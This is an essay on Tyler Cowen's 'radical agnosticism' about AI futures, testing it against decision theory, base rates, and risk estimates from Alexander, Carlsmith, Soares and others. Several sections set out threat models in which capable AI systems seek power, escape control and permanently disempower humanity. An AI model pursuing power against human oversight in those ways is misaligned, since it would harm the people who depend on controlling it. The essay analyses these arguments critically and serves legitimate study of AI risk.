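# Radical agnosticism about unforeseeable technological futures, and where it breaks down

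## What does radical agnosticism about technological futures claim?

Radical agnosticism about technological futures is the view that nobody can foresee the long-run results of a radically new technology, so any specific account of them is unlikely to be right, and that people should hold no strong view about how things will turn out. The economist Tyler Cowen named the view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He was writing about artificial intelligence and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. The ideas behind the view are older. Economists have argued since the 1920s about futures to which nobody can assign probabilities, and moral philosophers have asked for even longer what people ought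 to do when they cannot tell where an action will lead.

### Cowen's argument

For most Americans alive in 2023, Cowen writes, two things had always held: the United States dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technological change took place. AI ends the technological calm, in his view, and the political calm may end too. People who have known nothing else are poor judges of what comes next, and he reads nearly all the reactions around him, hopeful and fearful alike, as ways of coping. His argument is informal and full of asides, but it has an order:

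1. Nobody who lived at the beginning of fire, printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes that would follow.
2. AI is a technology of the same radical kind.
3. So nobody can foresee its long-term or even its medium-term results, though people can predict the short term, imperfectly.
4. So every specific scenario for AI, meaning every detailed account of how events unfold, is unlikely, and this includes the scenarios that end in catastrophe.
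5. So the right reply to somebody who predicts a high existential risk is radical agnosticism. One should not argue back on that person's terms.
6. The old stability will end whatever anyone does, and AI offers large benefits. So "we should take the plunge".

The history in step 1 concerns effects far removed from the invention. Cowen says the printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and, in combination with other innovations, also led to the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Printers in the 1450s could not have foreseen these effects.

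Step 2 needs more argument than Cowen gives it. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg rightly remarks that calling AI's effects as unpredictable as those of fire or the printing press is already a bold prediction. Plenty of inventions that looked momentous at the time didn't change much, and we would have to know a good deal about how far AI will go to group it with fire rather than the supersonic airliner. Cowen could answer that he is predicting the size of the change and leaving its direction open. That is coherent, but it means his agnosticism is only partial from the start.

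Cowen also offers an explanation for the pessimists' views. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, and stories of destruction are easier to tell. Describing how a whole society might hang together after a great change requires imagining many parts that fit, while describing its end only requires saying "boom!" So he thinks people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they go on, and that at some point their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" ought to pull them away. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper both argued that there are limits to what anyone can predict about a society. Cowen also mocks nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, an online forum where many of the arguments about AI risk took shape. His explanation may well be correct about some people, but it only covers how they came to their belief. A belief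 with a suspicious origin can still be true, so the case for Cowen's conclusion has to rest on steps 1 to 5.

Step 6 does not follow from the steps before it, and Cowen had reached it earlier by another route. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces part of a talk he gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022. He said he could see the case for simply stopping AI if somebody could wave a magic wand. But no global body can halt the work, he argued, so the question is whether the United States or China comes in first, and he wanted "full steam ahead". This is an argument from national rivalry, and someone who felt able to forecast the results of AI in detail could accept it just as easily. When The Free Press republished the essay (Cowen, 2023), the editor who introduced it also presented it as an argument that nobody can or will stop the technology,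 which is a claim about inevitability.

Others share Cowen's premises but reach different conclusions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a reply on his blog For Our Posterity, agreed that the plunge is under way but didn't think the choice between plunge and stasis was the main question. He wanted to discuss which precautions to take, above all how to keep reliable control over what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever made. In *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (The Irish Times, 2026), the columnist Martin Wolf argues that slowing down is rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. A reader can therefore accept Cowen's claim of ignorance without accepting his policy, and a separate argument is needed to show which policy, if any, ignorance favours.

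Cowen expects the absolute quantity of bad disruptions to be high, and he does not say that AI is safe. He calls existential catastrophe a distant possibility but does not rule it out. He supports constructive work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people work to improve every other technology too, and he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He had sounded less supportive three months earlier, in the talk that New Savanna quotes. There he suspected that people preoccupied with alignment had on balance made AI riskier, by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. He also doubted that their work would succeed, because even if they aligned 97% of powerful systems, the remaining 3% could reproduce and take over. He was reasoning from a specific scenario to a pessimistic conclusion about alignment,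 the habit he would warn against in March.

### Kinds of not knowing

"Nobody can foresee" covers several different conditions, and economists and decision theorists have separate words for them.

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the odds. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but he knows from experience roughly what share will, and he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, there is no well-founded probability. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. His situation is so nearly unique that he cannot count how often similar decisions succeeded, so he has to rely on judgement.

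In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always rank one against another. He gave the example of someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Sometimes, he thought, it is wrong to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not, and taking the umbrella is then an arbitrary choice. His 1937 article "The General Theory of Employment" listed matters on which there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote, adding that people still have to act and so do their best to overlook this.

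Knight's distinction is a practical problem for insurers. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that Insurance Services Office, which sets standards for the industry, has released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. The threats are new and there is little evidence about them, so neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price them.

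Deep uncertainty is a broader term. Analysts of long-term planning use it for situations where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Three siblings who inherit a house can be in this position. One expects the district to prosper and another expects it to decline, they have different theories of what moves house prices, and the third would keep the house at a loss because they grew up there. Better statistics would settle only part of this disagreement, because the siblings also value the house differently.

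Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possibilities. Travellers who booked flights to Europe for April 2010 may have considered strikes and fog, but hardly any considered that ash from an Icelandic volcano might close the airspace for days. The possibility never crossed most travellers' minds, so they made no judgement about it, not even that it was improbable.

Cowen's historical cases are mostly cases of unawareness. The early printers never considered the Reformation, even as a one-in-a-thousand possibility. This partly supports his fourth step, because an incomplete list of scenarios must leave some probability for the missing ones. But we can't tell from this whether the missing scenarios are mostly good or mostly bad.

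### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about science and AI, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and gave his own credence that AI will cause human extinction as 33%. He asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. Without at least a rough number, nobody can tell whether Cowen disagrees with a researcher who says 5%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) later described the alarm when millions of people outside specialist forums learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

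The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces spending on AI safety through the car airbag, which adds several hundred dollars to the price of a car and makes death less likely. Some invented figures show how the calculation goes. Suppose that the airbag costs $400, that the buyer values escaping death at $5 million, and that her credence that this airbag will save her life is 1 in 5,000. The expected benefit is

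$5,000,000 × 1/5,000 = $1,000,

and she should buy it. If her credence is 1 in 20,000, the expected benefit falls to $250 and she should not. The break-even point lies at 1 in 12,500.

Now suppose she knows only that the chance is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000. At a price of $400, the calculation doesn't settle whether she should buy, because buying is the better choice at one end of the range but not at the other. If the price drops to $200, buying is the better choice at every probability in the range. So someone can sometimes know what to do without knowing the exact probabilities.

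### Agnosticism about scenarios, outcomes and action

With these terms one can separate three views that Cowen runs together, and they differ a great deal in strength.

Agnosticism about scenarios holds that no detailed story about the future is likely. This is close to a truism, because adding a detail to a story can never raise its probability. If a story has nine parts, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given the parts before it, the whole story has about a 13% chance (0.8⁹). Cowen makes this kind of claim when he says that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" and when he mocks nine-part arguments. Most of his critics can accept all of this.

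Agnosticism about outcomes holds that nobody can give a probability even to an outcome class, a broad result such as "humanity survives" that a great many different scenarios share. The claim "No one can foresee those futures!" suggests this stronger view, as does Cowen's remark that no one is good at predicting the longer-term outcomes of radical technologies. In the key sentence, he calls existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", which treats an outcome class and detailed scenarios as the same kind of thing. Alexander criticizes the same move when he calls it a "safe uncertainty fallacy" to go from complete uncertainty to the belief that all will be well. Calling existential risk distant also gives it a low probability, however vaguely, which someone who is agnostic about outcomes cannot consistently do.

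Agnosticism about action holds that no option can count as better than another. Cowen comes nearest to it when he writes in his Marginal Revolution post that "we don't know how to respond psychologically, or for that matter substantively", but he is describing people caught unprepared by historical change, and by the end of the post he is clear about how to respond. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for having no idea whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. Cowen argued in a 2006 paper that cluelessness need not prevent anyone from acting.

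Cowen expects the good effects of ending the technological calm to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about a class of outcomes. This is consistent with his agnosticism if he is agnostic only about specific scenarios. An investor who holds shares in every listed company can expect the portfolio to grow without knowing which firms will flourish. But pessimists can reason the same way. They can say that humanity will probably lose control of systems more capable than itself, admit that they have no idea how, and be no more guilty of false precision than Cowen is. To answer them, he would have to discuss how likely that class of outcomes is, but under step 5, people should decline that discussion. If he is instead agnostic about classes of outcomes, step 5 has some force against the pessimists, but he has to give up his own optimism too.

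Cowen's best defence is probably the historical record. He says that anyone replaying world history would take the printing press without hesitation, and fire too. So he might claim that optimists can point to a long run of technologies that turned out well on balance, while pessimists have only stories. The record gives some reason for hope, but it is evidence about a class of outcomes, and others can examine it, starting with whether AI resembles the earlier inventions in the respects that made them turn out well. Someone who relies on the record in this way is forecasting from past cases and is no longer agnostic about outcomes.

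Cowen's later statements fit this reading. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling an audience in New York that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", although it will change most jobs. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the summary of a keynote in which he says that human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. In a talk on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board), he thinks society will need more than a year or two to absorb it, but less than the forty years the United States took to absorb electricity. These could count as the short-term predictions he always allowed, though the last is a stretch. That is harder to say of a suggestion he makes in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Cowen, 2026), that people who fear AI but will not bet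 on a crash may sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all". He commends the thought as words to live by. In practice, then, Cowen is agnostic about scenarios, fairly confident about outcomes and quite definite about action.

### Others who begin from the same ignorance

People with very different temperaments accept the premise that nobody can assign sound probabilities to such futures. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a response to the September 2026 debate over extinction odds, sharply criticizes AI researchers for putting probabilities on things for which they have no framework, and compares the practice to start-up founders' pitches. It treats the percentages as worthless but does not conclude that the danger is small. It takes the researchers' warnings as a sign that developers are rapidly advancing a technology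 that often does things they did not intend.

John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, give the fullest recent statement of this view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They revive Knight and Keynes's distinction and argue that economists were wrong to abandon it. Some uncertainty, they say, can be resolved by looking things up or described by a known probability distribution. They call the rest radical, and advise people facing it to ask "What is going on here?" before using numbers.

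One of Kay and King's examples is a 2011 meeting where Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops into a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers put the probability that bin Laden was there at anywhere from 95% down to 40% or lower. Obama, who went on to order the raid, replied that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know, and that a more exact figure would only have disguised this.

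## If every specific scenario is unlikely, is a bad outcome unlikely too?

Cowen reasons that since every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, existential catastrophe is a distant possibility. That doesn't follow, because many unlikely scenarios can end in catastrophe, and their probabilities add up.

### Counting scenarios

Suppose exactly one of 100 scenarios for advanced AI will come true, and each has a probability of 1%. If 30 of them end in disaster, the probability of disaster is 30 × 1% = 30%, even though each particular disaster is very unlikely.

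Suppose an optimist splits each of the 70 good scenarios into ten variants, for example by which country leads or which industries grow fastest. The list then has 700 good scenarios and the same 30 bad ones. If he gives all 730 equal weight, the probability of disaster falls to 30/730, or about 4%, only because he has described the good futures in more detail. If a pessimist instead splits each of the 30 bad scenarios into ten and leaves the 70 good ones undivided, equal weights put the probability of disaster at 300/370, or about 81%.

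The problem comes from giving every future equal weight. The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to tell apart, runs into it whenever there is more than one way to divide them. When a scenario with a probability of 1% is split into ten variants, the variants share that 1%, and the good futures still total 70%. So the number of futures someone can list has no bearing on the chance of disaster unless they also say how likely each one is. Cowen doesn't give these probabilities when he puts existential risk on a par with every other future.

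### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander calls Cowen's mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", and writes in Astral Codex Ten that people had made it before about when advanced AI would arrive. Because nobody could know when, they treated it as far off, and from 2017 onwards AI advanced faster than most of them expected.

Alexander's main example is a 100-mile-long alien starship that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't consider that a reason to relax. He then looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and finds three candidates, but he doesn't think any of them works.

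One argument for a low estimate is that death is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium for their reactor, or they might have died long ago and left an empty ship. If someone lists 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the danger seems to be 1%, and a more inventive person could get it below half a percent by splitting the other outcomes further. Alexander replies that the items on the list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" is much broader than a story about a religion that requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

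Another approach puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried, so that a danger nobody can prove is treated as having zero probability. Alexander compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the milder argument that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. That may be sensible advice, but dismissing a forecast only leaves us without an estimate of the risk and doesn't show that the risk is low.

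Alexander ends with his own rule, that a statement you know nothing about deserves a probability of 50%. The rule is doubtful, since it also depends on how you divide the possibilities. But he needs only the weaker point that a low probability requires a reason as much as a high one does, and that is surely right.

### Competing base rates

The remaining candidate, and the most serious, is an argument from base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and the base rate for things that wipe out humanity is very low. One might say that we need strong evidence to move far from that rate, and that nobody has such evidence under radical uncertainty.

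Alexander answers that it is hard to say which cases are similar. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, beginning with *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis*, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Members of the LessWrong forum call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class of cases. Aschenbrenner supplies a third class in For Our Posterity, where he treats advanced AI as a weapon. Few people think the right policy for a new weapon of unprecedented power is simply to go ahead.

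Each of Alexander's two records is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of a hundred inventions had carried an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the clean record does not show that the risk from a typical invention is close to zero. People could also only ever look back on a clean record, because a failure would have left nobody to record it. In the hominid record, no earlier species designed the one that followed, and it is far from settled whether each successor wiped out its predecessor. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about the common comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that chimpanzees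 are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Alexander is right that somebody who relies on a base rate has to argue for it, but the argument doesn't have to be hopeless. Printing presses and steam engines did what people used them to do. The record of inventions is a fair guide if AI systems remain tools in that sense, but a poor one if they come to pursue their own aims against human resistance. People can study which is happening, and the answer should affect how much weight each record gets.

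Ignorance can also keep an estimate high. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observes that people who work on existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He says that someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival may reasonably put its probability at something like 10%. Researchers soon replace that figure with a better one if they can examine the threat closely, but it may remain at 10% if the threat is hard to analyse. A pessimist who arrived at an estimate this way has no more evidence than Cowen has.

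### Did Cowen conclude that "it'll be fine"?

Alexander sums up Cowen's conclusion as "it'll be fine". That is an unfair account of why Cowen wants to go ahead. Cowen expects great upheaval and does not rule out extinction. He raises the objection that nobody would board a plane under radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers in the Marginal Revolution post that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old stability will end with or without AI, so the question is whether "we at least get something for our trouble". This argument compares two dangerous courses, and someone could accept it and still expect things to go badly.

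It is a fairer account of how he treats the risk itself. Cowen writes that AI risk can be put on a par with other distant possibilities, but that this "simply should not impress you very much", and here he does use ignorance to make a danger look smaller. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) shares a summary of his position in which the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom over a risk that is "far from certain". In an interview with The Point, which supplied the headline for the Stanford blog post *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. It is reasonable to ask for a convincing case, but he asks only the pessimists for one. Someone who really had no view would also ask for one from people who expect humanity to survive.

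### How detail and lists distort judgement

Psychologists have found two habits of mind that bear on this dispute, and both of them affect optimists and pessimists alike.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the coming year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break was. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the combined scenario easier to believe.

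This supports Cowen's suspicion of nine-part arguments, because each new part can make a story more persuasive while making it less probable. The same suspicion should apply to a detailed story in which AI cures the major diseases and then makes everyone rich.

Tversky and Derek Koehler described the other habit in 1994, in their support theory. They found that people judge a broad class to be more likely when its members are spelled out. When they asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had an unnatural cause, the average answer was 32%. When they asked other students separately about accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, the answers added up to 53%. The estimate for natural causes likewise rose from 58% to 73% when students considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately.

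The experiment doesn't show that spelling a class out brings people closer to the truth, so it doesn't establish that Cowen underrates catastrophe by treating it as a single class, though he may. About 8% of American deaths then had unnatural causes. The students who judged the class as a whole guessed far too high, and those given a list guessed even higher. Nor can both sets of detailed answers be right, since 53% and 73% add up to 126%. Someone who reads about engineered plagues, rogue drones and runaway factories, and then compares these detailed scenarios with just "humanity survives", will probably raise her estimate of catastrophe whether or not she has learned anything. To judge fairly, she would have to divide both sides in comparable detail and check that her numbers added up to 100%.

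### Must many things go wrong, or many things go right?

People who work on AI risk disagree about which outcome, good or bad, requires many things to be true at once. An argument is conjunctive if all of its parts must be true for the conclusion to follow, and disjunctive if any one of several routes to the conclusion is enough.

Carlsmith gives the best-known conjunctive argument for catastrophe. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gives each premise a credence, assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiplies the credences.

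| By 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
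| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

He put the total at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% the following year. The method lets readers see where they disagree and lets researchers look for evidence on one claim at a time, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does with a list of claims adapted from his premises. But the total is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences raises it from 5% to 12%.

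Carlsmith lists other weaknesses himself. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may doubt the later ones more than they should. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high credence, so adding premises tends to lower the final probability. Someone who gives every premise 50% will arrive at 12.5% after three premises and less than 2% after six. And since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, the product is a lower bound. But Carlsmith also warns that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things it requires.

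Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, gives a three-premise version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His credences in the premises are roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from their different beliefs about AI, since no rearrangement of the premises would turn Carlsmith's beliefs into 77%.

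Soares also thinks it is the good outcome that depends on a list of conditions, and that failure at any of them could be enough for ruin. Writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. To avoid it, governments and competing companies would have to leave a careful developer enough time. Researchers would have to see every lethal technical problem in advance and solve it. The organisation that got there first would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

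When people know little, their estimate of the risk depends heavily on which conditions they are asked about. If catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is 12.5%. If survival requires three such conditions, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%. A person who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question can therefore seem optimistic or pessimistic, depending on whether the questions list conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

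The items on Soares's list are not independent, as he acknowledges. A world competent enough to manage one of them would probably manage the others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity turns out to be competent. If it does, each of three tasks has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each task then has a 41% chance overall. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a survival probability of about 7%, but the correct figure is 22%. Soares accepts that adding more problems to the list cannot push survival below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence, but he thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of COVID-19.

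In his responses to Soares's comments, Carlsmith reasonably says that a survival list depends above all on the claim that people need everything on it, and that this claim should not get 100%. A research community that is only fairly competent might still solve an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, points out that Soares also treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended this assumption by arguing that human reasoning is poor compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play at Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He calls this a strong hint, but the comparison is limited because a Go program can play millions of games under exact rules and learn at once who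 won, and nobody can practise taking over the world in that way.

Parts of the pessimists' case require only one of several things to be true. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. That makes it more likely that AI will outperform humans, but it leaves open what such systems would do with their abilities. The deeper disagreement is about what happens if nobody takes special care. If highly capable systems would normally leave people in charge, a catastrophe would require a series of failures, whereas if they would normally take control, people would have to succeed at a series of things to prevent one.

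### Can the ending be clear when the story isn't?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen without relying on any particular scenario. He expects most outcomes to be existentially bad by his own values once AI systems are much more capable than people and human minds no longer do most of the world's effective planning. He thinks this conclusion holds even without many or most of the detailed assumptions.

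The form of that argument is fine. Someone who leaves an ice cube on a warm table can be sure it will melt, even though they can't predict the shape of the puddle. But that confidence comes from knowing how heat works. Mowshowitz needs similar knowledge about AI, and he can't get it from the details being unclear.

He relies partly on a generalisation from experience, that much more powerful things displace less powerful ones. This is real evidence, though it comes from cases, such as industrial countries dominating others, in which the weaker side did not build the stronger one. Elsewhere he suggests that a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and would see that most of them contain little of value. This repeats the equal-weights mistake with a much longer list. Developers do not choose minds at random, just as engineers do not choose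 arrangements of steel and cable at random, which is why bridges stand even though most possible arrangements would collapse.

Mowshowitz could reply that developers choose badly, and Carlsmith gives a reason to worry that they do. He writes that developers using current methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems acquire. Experiments can provide evidence about this claim, since it concerns how training works. Some researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems, including theorems by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even a sound theorem about most possible goals would be little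 evidence about real systems unless training tended to produce the goals the theorem covers.

The details matter for another reason, even to somebody who is sure that the overall danger is high. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes several ways things could go badly and notes that a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, governments might restrict access to powerful models to keep them from dangerous people, but the same restrictions could help a few people use AI to concentrate power. A government could not decide whether to restrict access if it knew only the overall probability of disaster.

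### Why destruction is easier to describe

Cowen's explanation of pessimism, that destruction is easier to describe than survival, deserves more credit than Alexander gives it. Support theory suggests how prolonged argument could make people gloomier. People can easily think of many separate ways to die, while survival remains a single vague possibility. The essay *Beyond catastrophe* similarly criticises Carlsmith's report for concentrating on failures and overlooking the chance of equally profound and lasting benefits.

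People are also bad at allowing for what a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. People who saw a version without several major branches raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Any list is likely to omit the ways a society adapts to a shock, because most of them depend on what millions of people will think of at the time. Someone who listed everything that must go right for a large city to eat tomorrow, and multiplied the probabilities, would predict famine, because the list would leave out shops finding other suppliers and customers buying something else. Hayek made this kind of point, and it counts against Soares's list too, since some of the things he thinks humanity needs may have substitutes that nobody has thought of yet.

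But destruction is easy to describe partly because it is easy to bring about, so the ease of describing it does not always reflect a bias. A watch has many parts that must fit together and many ways to break, so it is more likely to break than to repair itself. Cowen himself says that it is easier to destroy than to create, and taken alone, that is a reason for some pessimism. The city's food supply recovers from mistakes because the people who make them, or their competitors, can try something else the next day. The two sides disagree about whether people would get the same chance after a serious failure with AI.

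Cowen's point gives people a reason to lower an estimate reached by long argument, but it doesn't establish by how much. If Alexander decided that half of his 33% came from the drift towards pessimism, his estimate would still be above 16%. Carlsmith felt that visions of the future like his are generally wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed them with were already worried, so he tried to adjust his figures for both and published an estimate of about 5%.

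## How far can technological futures be foreseen?

Cowen's examples of fire, printing and fossil fuels cannot show that the results of a radical technology are always unforeseeable. Philosophers have tried to show this by argument, and researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Karl Popper believed he had a proof. In the preface he wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages, as many Marxists claimed to do. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his steps, and the core of them is short:

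1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The whole argument depends on step 2. Popper defended it briefly by saying that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. For example, anyone who had fully worked out the internet in 1957 would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this fell short of a logical proof. His fuller argument, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982, aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

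Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows an answer he doesn't know. But this doesn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The objection is fair, but it barely weakens Cowen's argument, since hardly anyone doubts that there are discoveries to come.

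A more important weakness here is that people can know what an invention will do before they know how to make it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without being able to build a set. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, makes this point against the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She had argued in a video that nobody can say what operations a machine would need to carry out to build machines smarter than people, because anyone who knew would have built them already. She concluded that there was no rational basis for concern. Häggström replies that this reasoning would require dismissing every technology that does not exist yet, along with a century of economists' growth forecasts, which assume new technology. By the same reasoning, President Roosevelt should have dismissed the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein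 and Leo Szilard warned him about atomic weapons.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that people can foresee a technology more exactly as they learn more of its mechanism, but that this does not make its politics easier to predict. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells was right that atoms would yield a terrible weapon, but his bombs, dropped by airmen, go on exploding for weeks, and the war ends in a world government. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, but he did not know of any element that would sustain one. By the time of the letter to Roosevelt, physicists had discovered fission and Szilard could name uranium.

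Popper wrote in the same preface that his argument leaves people free to predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. It rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. The economic journalist Samuel Brittan, whom Popper's publisher Routledge quotes, went further and thought the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper's argument supports agnosticism about any scenario that depends on a particular discovery, but it doesn't show how much an outcome such as human survival depends on discoveries nobody has made.

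### Prophecies and patterns

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which is a claim about what nobody can know yet. He holds that when new knowledge will significantly affect events, no good explanation can predict the outcome or even its probability. People in 1900 could not have assigned a probability to the internet, because they had never thought of it. Deutsch adds that prophecy tends to be pessimistic, because people can foresee a problem more easily than a solution nobody has invented. In 1798 Thomas Malthus foresaw population growth but not the discoveries that would feed the larger population.

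Deutsch's claim implies that people should be agnostic about broad outcomes as well as detailed scenarios, which seems too strong. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he slowed the rate to every two years, and the trend then continued for decades, although engineers had to invent a great deal to sustain it. Deutsch could answer that Moore had a trend but no explanation, and that nobody can tell from a trend alone when it will stop. That is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, and chip makers also helped make Moore's forecast come true by planning around it. Still, people who relied on the forecast did much better than people who held that nothing could be said about the future.

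In *Finding Our Way* (Harris and Deutsch), Deutsch calls the outlook positive but says there is no guarantee that civilization or the species will survive, so his view does not make catastrophe a distant possibility.

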